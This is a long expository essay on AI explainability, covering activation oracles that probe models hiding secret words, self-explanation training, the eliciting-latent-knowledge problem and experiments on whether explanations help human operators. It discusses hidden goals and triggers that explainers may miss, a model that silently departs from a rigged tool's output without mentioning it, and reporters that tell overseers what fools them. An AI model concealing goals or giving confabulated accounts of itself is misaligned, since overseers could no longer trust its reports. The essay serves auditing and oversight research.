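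Activation oracles answer questions, so an auditor might ask one how sure it is. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on models that were hiding one of 20 secret words. Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored at 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. The scores the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle gave 100 for practically every answer, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong.

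It worked better to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score. In one example, the oracle stated 100 per cent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but its agreement was 75 per cent for the right one and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

The best method was to give up free answers altogether. Torrielli and colleagues calculated how probable the oracle found each of the 20 words and took the most probable one. This made every oracle more accurate:

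| Target model | Correct in free text | Correct from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

In free text, the oracles often wrote a general word such as "secret" or "password", even when they had enough information to pick the right word from a list. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can give the oracle a list of possibilities to choose from. An auditor searching for an unknown fault can't write such a list and has to rely on repeated answers to decide what to examine first.

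No measure of confidence will help if the oracle has learned to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles did worst on the secret word that was present throughout training. Oracles trained on models with a different secret found the word 71 per cent of the time, less often than an oracle trained on the ordinary model but about twice as often as oracles trained on models with the same secret. Training on models with secrets therefore made the oracles somewhat worse in general, but much worse at finding the word that was always present. Perhaps they learned to ignore it because it never helped distinguish one training example from another.

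If an auditor trains an oracle on the model under suspicion to learn that model's peculiarities, the oracle could learn to ignore a hidden goal that affects all the model's activations. The oracle's failure to mention a hidden goal would then be no evidence that the model has none.

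## If a model and its explainer are joined into one system, is the whole transparent?

Suppose the bank with the postcode rule buys an explainer and builds it into the same software as its scoring model. An applicant fills in a form and gets a decision and a reason. She never deals with the scoring model alone, and she can't tell the two programs apart. The bank could then argue that its system is transparent because it gives reasons for its decisions.

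### The bank and its spokeswoman

This argument has some merit, because transparency depends on what a given person needs to understand, and this applicant needs to understand the whole product. A whole can also do things that none of its parts can. For example, a clerk can explain why they rejected a form, even though no single part of their brain can.

Firms are a closer comparison. When a bank's credit committee rejects an application, a spokeswoman who was not at the meeting may write to the applicant to explain why. We usually accept her letter as the bank's explanation, although she did not make the decision.

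We accept a bank's refusal letter as the bank's explanation because the spokeswoman who writes it has normally read the committee's minutes. If the committee had refused for a different reason, she would have written a different letter. The letter may also commit the bank to something. If it lists a missing payslip as the only problem and the applicant sends the payslip, the bank has to reconsider or admit that the letter was wrong. If the spokeswoman never contacted the committee and wrote whatever sounded plausible, she would still work for the bank, but the applicant would learn nothing about its reasons from her letter.

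### What a new boundary leaves unchanged

The postcode bank's software works like the spokeswoman who guesses. Its explainer is the income-based surrogate described earlier, so a woman refused because of her postcode is told that her income was too low. She finds a better-paid job and is refused again. Selling the two programs as one product does not make the explanation depend on the postcode.

The same thing can happen inside one person. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient, P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. Then they asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half had not seen the snow, and when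 they asked him why he chose those pictures, he said that the chicken went with the claw and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

People with intact brains make similar mistakes. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson drew on experiments in which researchers manipulated the cause of people's behaviour and then asked them to explain that behaviour. *A first person access* reports that most people gave an explanation without noticing the manipulation. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have "little or no direct access" to their higher mental processes.

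They also found that outsiders who only heard about a situation often explained the behaviour the same way as the people who had been in it. Both groups were probably relying on general beliefs about why people do things. Such explanations are often right, but a person who relies on these beliefs to explain their own decision is no better a source than an informed outsider.

### Two tests

The honest spokeswoman's letter is useful because it depends on what the committee decided, and because the bank's later decisions may depend on it. We can test for both kinds of connection in an AI system:

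- The cause test: if the causes of the decision change, does the explanation change with them?
- The edit test: if someone edits the explanation, does the decision change?

A system can pass one test and fail the other. A car's speedometer passes the cause test because the needle moves when the speed changes, but it fails the other test because pushing the needle does not make the car go faster.

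*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple version of the cause test. A language model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report and has to choose an interpretation. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The model's explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changes its choice, and leave it out otherwise.

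A model could sometimes pass by luck, since "secretly" looks important whether or not it affected the choice. A harder test is to change something inside the model and leave the text alone, because an explainer that only guesses from the text then has no new information.

The table applies both tests to four arrangements. The last is a concept bottleneck model, in which a network first scores a few named concepts and a separate stage then computes the decision from those scores alone.

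| Arrangement | Does the explanation change when the causes of the decision change? | Does the decision change when someone edits the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate attached to outputs | Only if the outputs it imitates change and someone refits it | No |
| Verbaliser reading activations | Sometimes, if the cause is present in the activation and the description mentions it | Only if someone turns the edited text back into an activation and inserts it |
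| Model asked to explain its answer | Sometimes, and more often after special training | No, because the answer comes first |
| Concept bottleneck model | Yes for the concept scores, but they do not show what caused them | Yes |

The rhyme experiment with the rabbit and the mouse was an edit test for a verbaliser, and the edit worked about half the time. But the researchers had to build the path from the description back to the target model themselves. In normal use, as Denamganaï points out, a separate model writes the description afterwards, and the description never influences what the target model does.

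### Computing the decision from the explanation

Suppose our first bank receives payslips and account statements instead of a tidy form. A network processes these documents and outputs two answers, whether the applicant's income is high and whether her debt is low. The bank's usual formula then turns the answers into a score.

One applicant has low debt and a good income from freelance work, but the network misses her freelance payments. It outputs "no" for good income and "yes" for low debt, so she gets 20 points and the bank refuses the loan. A clerk who sees these answers can correct the first, which raises the applicant's score to 90, and the bank approves the loan. The explanation cannot leave out anything the formula used, because the two answers are the formula's only inputs.

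However, only the formula is transparent. The clerk can't tell from the two answers why the network judged the applicant's income to be low. If the network had learned to infer low income from the postcode on her statements, the bank would refuse everyone in that postcode for "low income", and the formula would still look fair. The clerk could catch this by comparing the answers with the documents, since "high income" has a meaning outside the model. That would be much harder with a concept such as "reliable character".

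The network can pass on more information without a reader noticing if it gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations, while two scores between 0 and 1, each with two decimal places, have 101 × 101 = 10,201. A network trained together with the decision stage could learn to give 0.71 instead of 0.70 to people from a certain postcode, and a complicated decision stage could learn to treat 0.71 very differently from 0.70. A person reading the scores would see only that both incomes were fairly high.

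The predictive concept decoder described earlier also has a bottleneck, but it is inside the explainer. An auditor who edits its list of 16 concepts may change the decoder's answer about the target model, but won't change how the target model behaves.

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are an intermediate case. The model computes its answer partly from the written reasoning, so editing the reasoning can change the answer. But the model still has the original prompt and can use information from it that isn't in the reasoning. In a true bottleneck, the decision stage would receive only the reasoning.

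### Models that explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking a language model to explain its own answer does not remove the need for an explainer. When asked for an explanation, the model runs again and produces likely next words, just as it did for the answer. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

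Sarkar's examples include the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases.

Sarkar thinks exoplanations can still be useful. People rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons either, and arguments for and against an answer can help a user judge it. Sarkar would have the system state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer such arguments without presenting them as explanations of that behaviour.

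A model has some information about the process behind its answer, though the claim that it cannot describe that process assumes it has none. When it explains an answer in the same conversation, it can draw on the activations it computed for the earlier words, which contain some of its intermediate results. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses these results.

Without special training, models seem to explain their own computations poorly. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be. The untrained model was correct 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on examples of how removing the hint had affected its answers,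 it was correct 83.4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also trained a Llama model on the same task, with Qwen as the target, and it reached only 58.1 per cent. They see this as evidence of privileged access, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a model's ability to use internal information about itself that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Li and colleagues trained a copy to explain the unchanged original, which they acknowledge is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained model explains its current behaviour or the old behaviour in its training examples. For example, a model might answer A with a hint and B without it before training, but B both times afterwards. It would then have been trained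 to say that removing the hint changes its answer, which is no longer true.

Guo and colleagues trained models on such outdated explanations, with a penalty that kept the models' behaviour fairly close to the original. They then looked at cases where the correct explanation had changed with the behaviour. In these cases, the models' explanations fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for questions with hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements about Reddit posts and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. This is a good result on the cause test, since the models gave explanations that contradicted their training examples.

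The training examples did not have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations in the training examples with Llama's, although the two agreed in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

The researchers also changed activations inside the model. Changes with a large effect on the answer tended to have a large effect on the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The penalty seems to matter a lot. Each model learned to explain only one narrow kind of decision.

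### Accurate reports and lucky ones

A self-report can be accurate without depending on the process it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy from grounding. A report is grounded if it arises from the same internal cause as the behaviour.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences. For example, it chose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training examples contained only the choices, not the preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it gave each feature.

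| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of self-reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences, and it learned to report them without any training on reports. Smaller versions also learned to choose well but did not learn to report their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of what they chose.

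Atkinson and colleagues think the difference lies in where the model stores the preferences. They taught more characters to early and late versions of the model and measured which of its 64 layers mattered most. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both the accurate and inaccurate models. It also mattered most for choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones choosing relied most on layer 49. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, its reports became much more accurate. Developers may therefore be able to make a model better at explaining itself by controlling where it stores what it learns.

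They also scored how similar the computations for choosing and reporting were, without looking at what the reports contained. Across 32 pairs of models, the score averaged 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped too much for the score to show whether a particular model's reports were grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", like a spokeswoman who guesses the committee's reasons correctly and whose letters would be right only until the committee changed its policy.

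### Does a model know itself better than others do?

The evidence on privileged access is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they used edited prompts to study unexpected behaviour in real conversations. They trained Qwen and Llama models to predict how the edits would change their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, than that of other models.

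The advantage may depend on the task. Li and colleagues used one kind of hint, but the edits in real conversations were so varied that general knowledge of how language models behave may have mattered more. An informed outsider also has that knowledge, as in Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

Training can also make explanations more convincing without making them more reliable. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, then gave these to other models that had to predict that behaviour. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

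### Using a copy as the explainer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build their verbaliser from a copy of the target model. The copy already represents information in the same way as the target, so it can interpret the target's activations more easily. Li and colleagues measured this advantage by training several models to describe activations from Llama-3.1-8B. A simulator used the descriptions to predict where in a text a pattern of activity would occur, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and where it did occur, multiplied by 100.

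| Explainer | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (much larger) | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (from another developer) | 21.1 |

The earlier version did almost as well as the copy, so the explainer apparently needs to be similar to the target but doesn't have to be identical to it. A larger explainer that was less similar to the target did worse.

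The drawback is that a copy is less independent and may have the same blind spots as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put that trigger into words, so a verbaliser built from it might miss the trigger too.

A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model may also describe information that did not come from the activation. In one experiment, developers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in the systems that score language models during training. The verbaliser sometimes named the study, although its own training text never mentioned it. It had started as a copy of this model, however, and so had already retained some information from the documents. Its description was informative about the model whether the name came from the activation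 or from the copy, but the mention alone does not show that the model was using that information at that moment.

One compromise is to make the explainer from a copy of the model taken before the change that an auditor wants to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on ordinary models and then used them on altered versions. In one test, they had taught the altered models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, so it could not get the answer from the prompt or from its own training. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the oracle read something from the activations, but the oracle misses most of what the altered model has learned.

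### Who explains the explainer?

A language model that explains another language model is itself too complex to read, and neither an oracle nor a verbaliser shows how it arrived at a statement. We could train another model to explain the verbaliser, but we would then need a reason to trust that model.

This regress is a problem only when nobody can check the explanation without relying on the explainer. The bank can test a claim about income by changing the income on the application and running its model again, without understanding how the explainer works.

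Claims about a model's internal states are harder to check, but can sometimes be tested. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then used a different method to estimate how strongly internal features affected the output, and found that features for an answer ending in 91 had outweighed those for the tool's result.

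A check on an explainer is more useful if its errors are independent of the explainer's. Two verbalisers built from the same model and trained on the same texts may agree because they share a mistake. Li and colleagues recommend always validating a model's account of itself in high-stakes cases with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on its inputs.

For some claims, no check is available. People then have to trust an explainer because it was right about the things they could check.

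### Truth and what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why that kind of trust can fail. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses those predictions to choose actions with good-looking results. In their main example, the system protects a diamond in a vault. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a hacked camera still showed it in place. The prediction model might contain the information that the diamond was gone, even though its predicted picture showed the diamond in the vault.

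We could get this information by training a reporter, a system that reads the prediction model's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the correct answers for cases they could check. But two very different reporters would give those answers: a direct translator, which reports what the prediction model represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the camera would believe.

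| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | No | Yes | Yes, if the picture fools them |

If the training examples include only cases with a working camera, both reporters get a perfect score, so training cannot distinguish them. More examples of the same kind would not help. Adding cases that fool the people who supply the answers would make things worse, because training would then penalise the translator for giving true answers. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots. Even if people make no mistakes in their list of answers, training an AI on that list does not favour the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

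One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is happening in the world. Two situations can produce identical camera pictures even though the diamond is safe in only one of them. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, but the translator can give different ones. This is a version of the cause test in which everything a person can see stays the same. However, a reporter could also get the reward by changing its answers based on an irrelevant hidden detail, so passing the test would not show that its answers were true.

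Activation oracles closely resemble this reporter, since they too learn from questions with known answers. When text inversion occurs, they answer as a reader of the text would. Natural language autoencoders instead learn mainly from reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the target model would not, since training rewards it for describing everything in the activation. But this method replaces one source of error with another, because a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

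The tests with secret words can expose a human simulator, because an oracle that only works out what a reader would believe could not reliably name the word. But the tests work only for secrets that researchers planted.

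## Do explanations help operators catch a model's mistakes?

At the first bank, the employee who decides on a loan may overrule the model's score. If she always follows the score, her review changes no decisions. To decide better than the model, she has to overrule it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. An explanation helps her do this only if it gives her some way to tell whether the model is wrong.

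Suppose a bank officer reviews applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of every 100. She follows the advice 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She makes 56 correct decisions by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in all. The bank then adds an explainer, which makes all the advice more convincing, and she follows it 80 per cent of the time. She now makes 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions. Her accuracy has risen by six percentage points, but she catches only four of the model's 20 mistakes instead of six.

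For a yes-or-no decision, her accuracy *A* is:

$$A = p\,f_R + (1-p)(1-f_W)$$

Suppose a model is right in a share *p* of cases, and an operator follows it with frequency *f_R* when it is right and *f_W* when it is wrong. If both frequencies rise by *δ*, the operator's accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*δ*, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. Better average accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an operator is catching mistakes, so researchers also have to measure over-reliance, or how often operators follow the model when it is wrong.

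### Feeling sure and deciding well

An operator may feel that an explanation helped when it did not. Researchers therefore test whether explanations help by comparing people who work alone, people who receive only the model's output, and people who receive the output with an explanation.

Results are hard to interpret when a study doesn't test people with the model but without explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) discusses an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than on their own. But the experiment didn't test them with the model alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

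*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people answered difficult questions, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the model was right about 76 per cent of the time, so most of them would have done better by copying its answers.

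### Reviews, fraud and diagnosis

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies had reported a benefit from explanations in tasks where the model alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one of these studies, people alone detected deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy, the two together with 74.6 per cent, and the model alone with 87.0 per cent.

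Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were 89 per cent accurate, and those for whom LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer were 88 per cent accurate. Explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

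The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate when it was wrong about a beer review or a logic question. Even highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve the results for reviews.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the model's answer helps only if the operator can work out the right one.

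In these experiments, ordinary internet users did tasks that needed little training. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real payments that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. The analysts were right 62.0 per cent of the time with the payment data alone, 51.0 per cent when the model's score was added, and between 56.5 and 59.7 per cent when they also had an explanation. The explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost by adding the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

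Amarasinghe and colleagues had the same analysts review payments they had not seen before. Fifteen per cent of these payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real work, compared with half in the earlier experiment. The analysts could now pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The researchers also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. As a check, they made fake explanations from randomly chosen features.

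| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |

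The real explanations did not significantly improve any measure of how well the analysts decided, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Accuracy can be a poor measure here, since the LIME row has both the highest accuracy and the largest loss. An analyst who approved every payment would be right about 85 per cent of the time but catch no fraud.

The analysts were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, which looks like the false sense of understanding that Babic and colleagues warned about. The analysts were less confident when they saw random features, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but their decisions were about as good with either. However, there were only three analysts, and they saw the random features after the real explanations, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

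A larger experiment tested whether clinicians could detect a model that was systematically wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. For some patients, the clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

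| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a starting accuracy of 73.0 per cent. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which was not a statistically significant difference. The true effect could have been anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

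The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This was a clue to the model's mistake, but to use it, a clinician had to recognise that a bright patch over a bone meant the model was estimating the patient's age. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still leave an operator unable to recognise a mistake.

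### Explanations written by language models

Most of these explanations were heat maps or lists of features, which many people find hard to read. A language model can put its reasons into ordinary sentences, but clearer explanations may also be more persuasive when the model is wrong.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Some also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but they made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong.

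GPT-4o's predictions were right only about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, and newer models would probably do better at both tasks. It also explained its own predictions, without a separate explainer. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Martens and others, in which a language model turned SHAP results for a different model into short stories. People who read the stories understood that model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw figures. But they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions, so there was no sign that the stories helped them decide when to follow it.

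*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Written explanations increased the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overruled incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. As in the bank example, people can make more correct decisions just by following a mostly accurate model more often.

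### Results across many experiments

Individual experiments differ in their tasks and explainers, so researchers have also combined their results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI systems performed together.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People helped by a model with explanations performed better on average than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with this help did better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

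Nearly all of that gain seems to come from the model's output. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the output improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which puts the average person with explanations ahead of about 54 per cent of those without them. Even this may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the weakest methods but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with the strongest. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

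The results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but the further improvement was not significant.

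### When explanations have helped

An explanation is more likely to expose a mistake if the operator can check it quickly. Suppose the explanation for the loan model's output is that the applicant's income is low, and her payslip is in the same file. The operator can compare them in a few seconds. If the explanation is instead that "spending pattern" contributed 12 points to her score, checking it might take longer than assessing the application from scratch, so the operator has to either trust it or ignore it.

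Some of the evidence fits this account. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explaining the model's answer made people about 5 per cent more accurate on book reviews that the model had got wrong, but less accurate on beer reviews that it had got wrong. Most people could classify those book reviews correctly on their own, so the model's mistakes were probably easier to notice. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model's output came with highlighted regions. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A radiologist can check whether a highlighted region contains a lesion.

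Operators may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis, comparing each team of person and model with whichever of the two did better alone. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 on the scale that Haag used. When people received both, the teams did better than that partner by 0.30, although the range of uncertainty included zero.

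Berger and colleagues stress that these are comparisons between different studies, and that none of the 74 studies deliberately varied whether people learned the correct answers. Feedback alone is evidently not enough, because Bansal and Marusich both gave it after every decision and still found no benefit from explanations. Bansal's teams also did better than either the person or the model alone when they had no explanations, so a team can do well on this measure for reasons other than explanations.

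In many jobs, useful feedback is hard to get. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its staff could work with explanations for a long time without learning which ones to distrust.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. A hospital that buys an explainer to save time may therefore be using it when it is most likely to mislead.

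### When the model changes

Even without good explanations, operators can learn from experience where a model tends to go wrong, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the resulting problem update opacity, meaning that experts cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

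Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic model and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the model, it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and history. The doctor doesn't know whether the update corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one, since an update that improves a model on average can make it worse for some patients.

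A heat map for the second patient would show what the current version relied on, but not what the update had changed. Hatherley concludes that ordinary post-hoc explanations cannot reduce update opacity. A hospital that kept the old version could run the same explainer on both and compare the results. This is close to Hatherley's suggestion of explanations that contrast two versions. The comparison would still need care, because an update that shifted SHAP's baseline could by itself change a symptom's contribution.

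Hatherley also considers giving users a summary of each update, though a list of general changes may not help a doctor with a particular patient. Another option is to limit how much an update disrupts what users have learned. Developers can measure this with a compatibility score:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about 930 but wrong about 60 of the original 900. The score is 840/900, or about 93 per cent. Although the new version is more accurate overall, a doctor who had good reason to trust the model with patients like those 60 will now get wrong advice about them. A hospital can use the score to see that this will happen, but the doctor can't use it to work out which patients are affected.

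### One tool among several

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine, claiming that they do more than help doctors predict a model's output. For example, they argue that an explanation can help a doctor justify a decision to a patient, especially when combined with information about how the developers built and tested the system.

Hatherley and colleagues also propose ways to reduce over-reliance. A hospital could make doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, or make them wait 30 seconds for its advice. It could also show them several possible diagnoses instead of one, so they have to compare them. The paper also calls for doctors to practice regularly with these systems and for hospitals to keep monitoring how the systems perform.

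The radiology experiment supports the claim that explanations can improve decisions under some conditions. But the average benefit is small, and the heat maps did little to help Jabbour's clinicians, so a hospital has little reason to expect the same improvement from another explainer. The hospital would have to test the explainer by comparing how well its own staff use the model with and without explanations. The test should include plenty of cases that the model gets wrong, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only five mistakes for doctors to catch in every 100 patients.

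## What can an auditor establish with an explainer?

An auditor has to judge the whole model, whereas an operator judges one case at a time. Much of what an auditor can establish depends on who runs the explainer. A government inspector may receive only the explanations that a bank produces, while a developer's own safety team can run any explainer on a model it is about to release.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everyone involved shares a goal, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. For example, a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, whereas a bank that has refused a loan gains nothing by helping the applicant show that the refusal was discriminatory.

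### Explanations from a company under inspection

A bank that has to explain a refusal can choose the explainer, its settings and the group of people with whom it compares the applicant. It also chose the model. Bordt and colleagues show that each of these choices can change the explanation:

- They ran four explainers on one model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to the ninth.
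- On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- Two models that predicted diabetes agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient about whom they agreed.
- In a small artificial example, a different comparison group moved almost the whole attribution from one feature to another.

A company can pick whichever result suits it without breaking any rule of the method. Researchers have also shown that a company can deliberately make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

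An auditor who sees only the explanations may not be able to tell whether the model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations for the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

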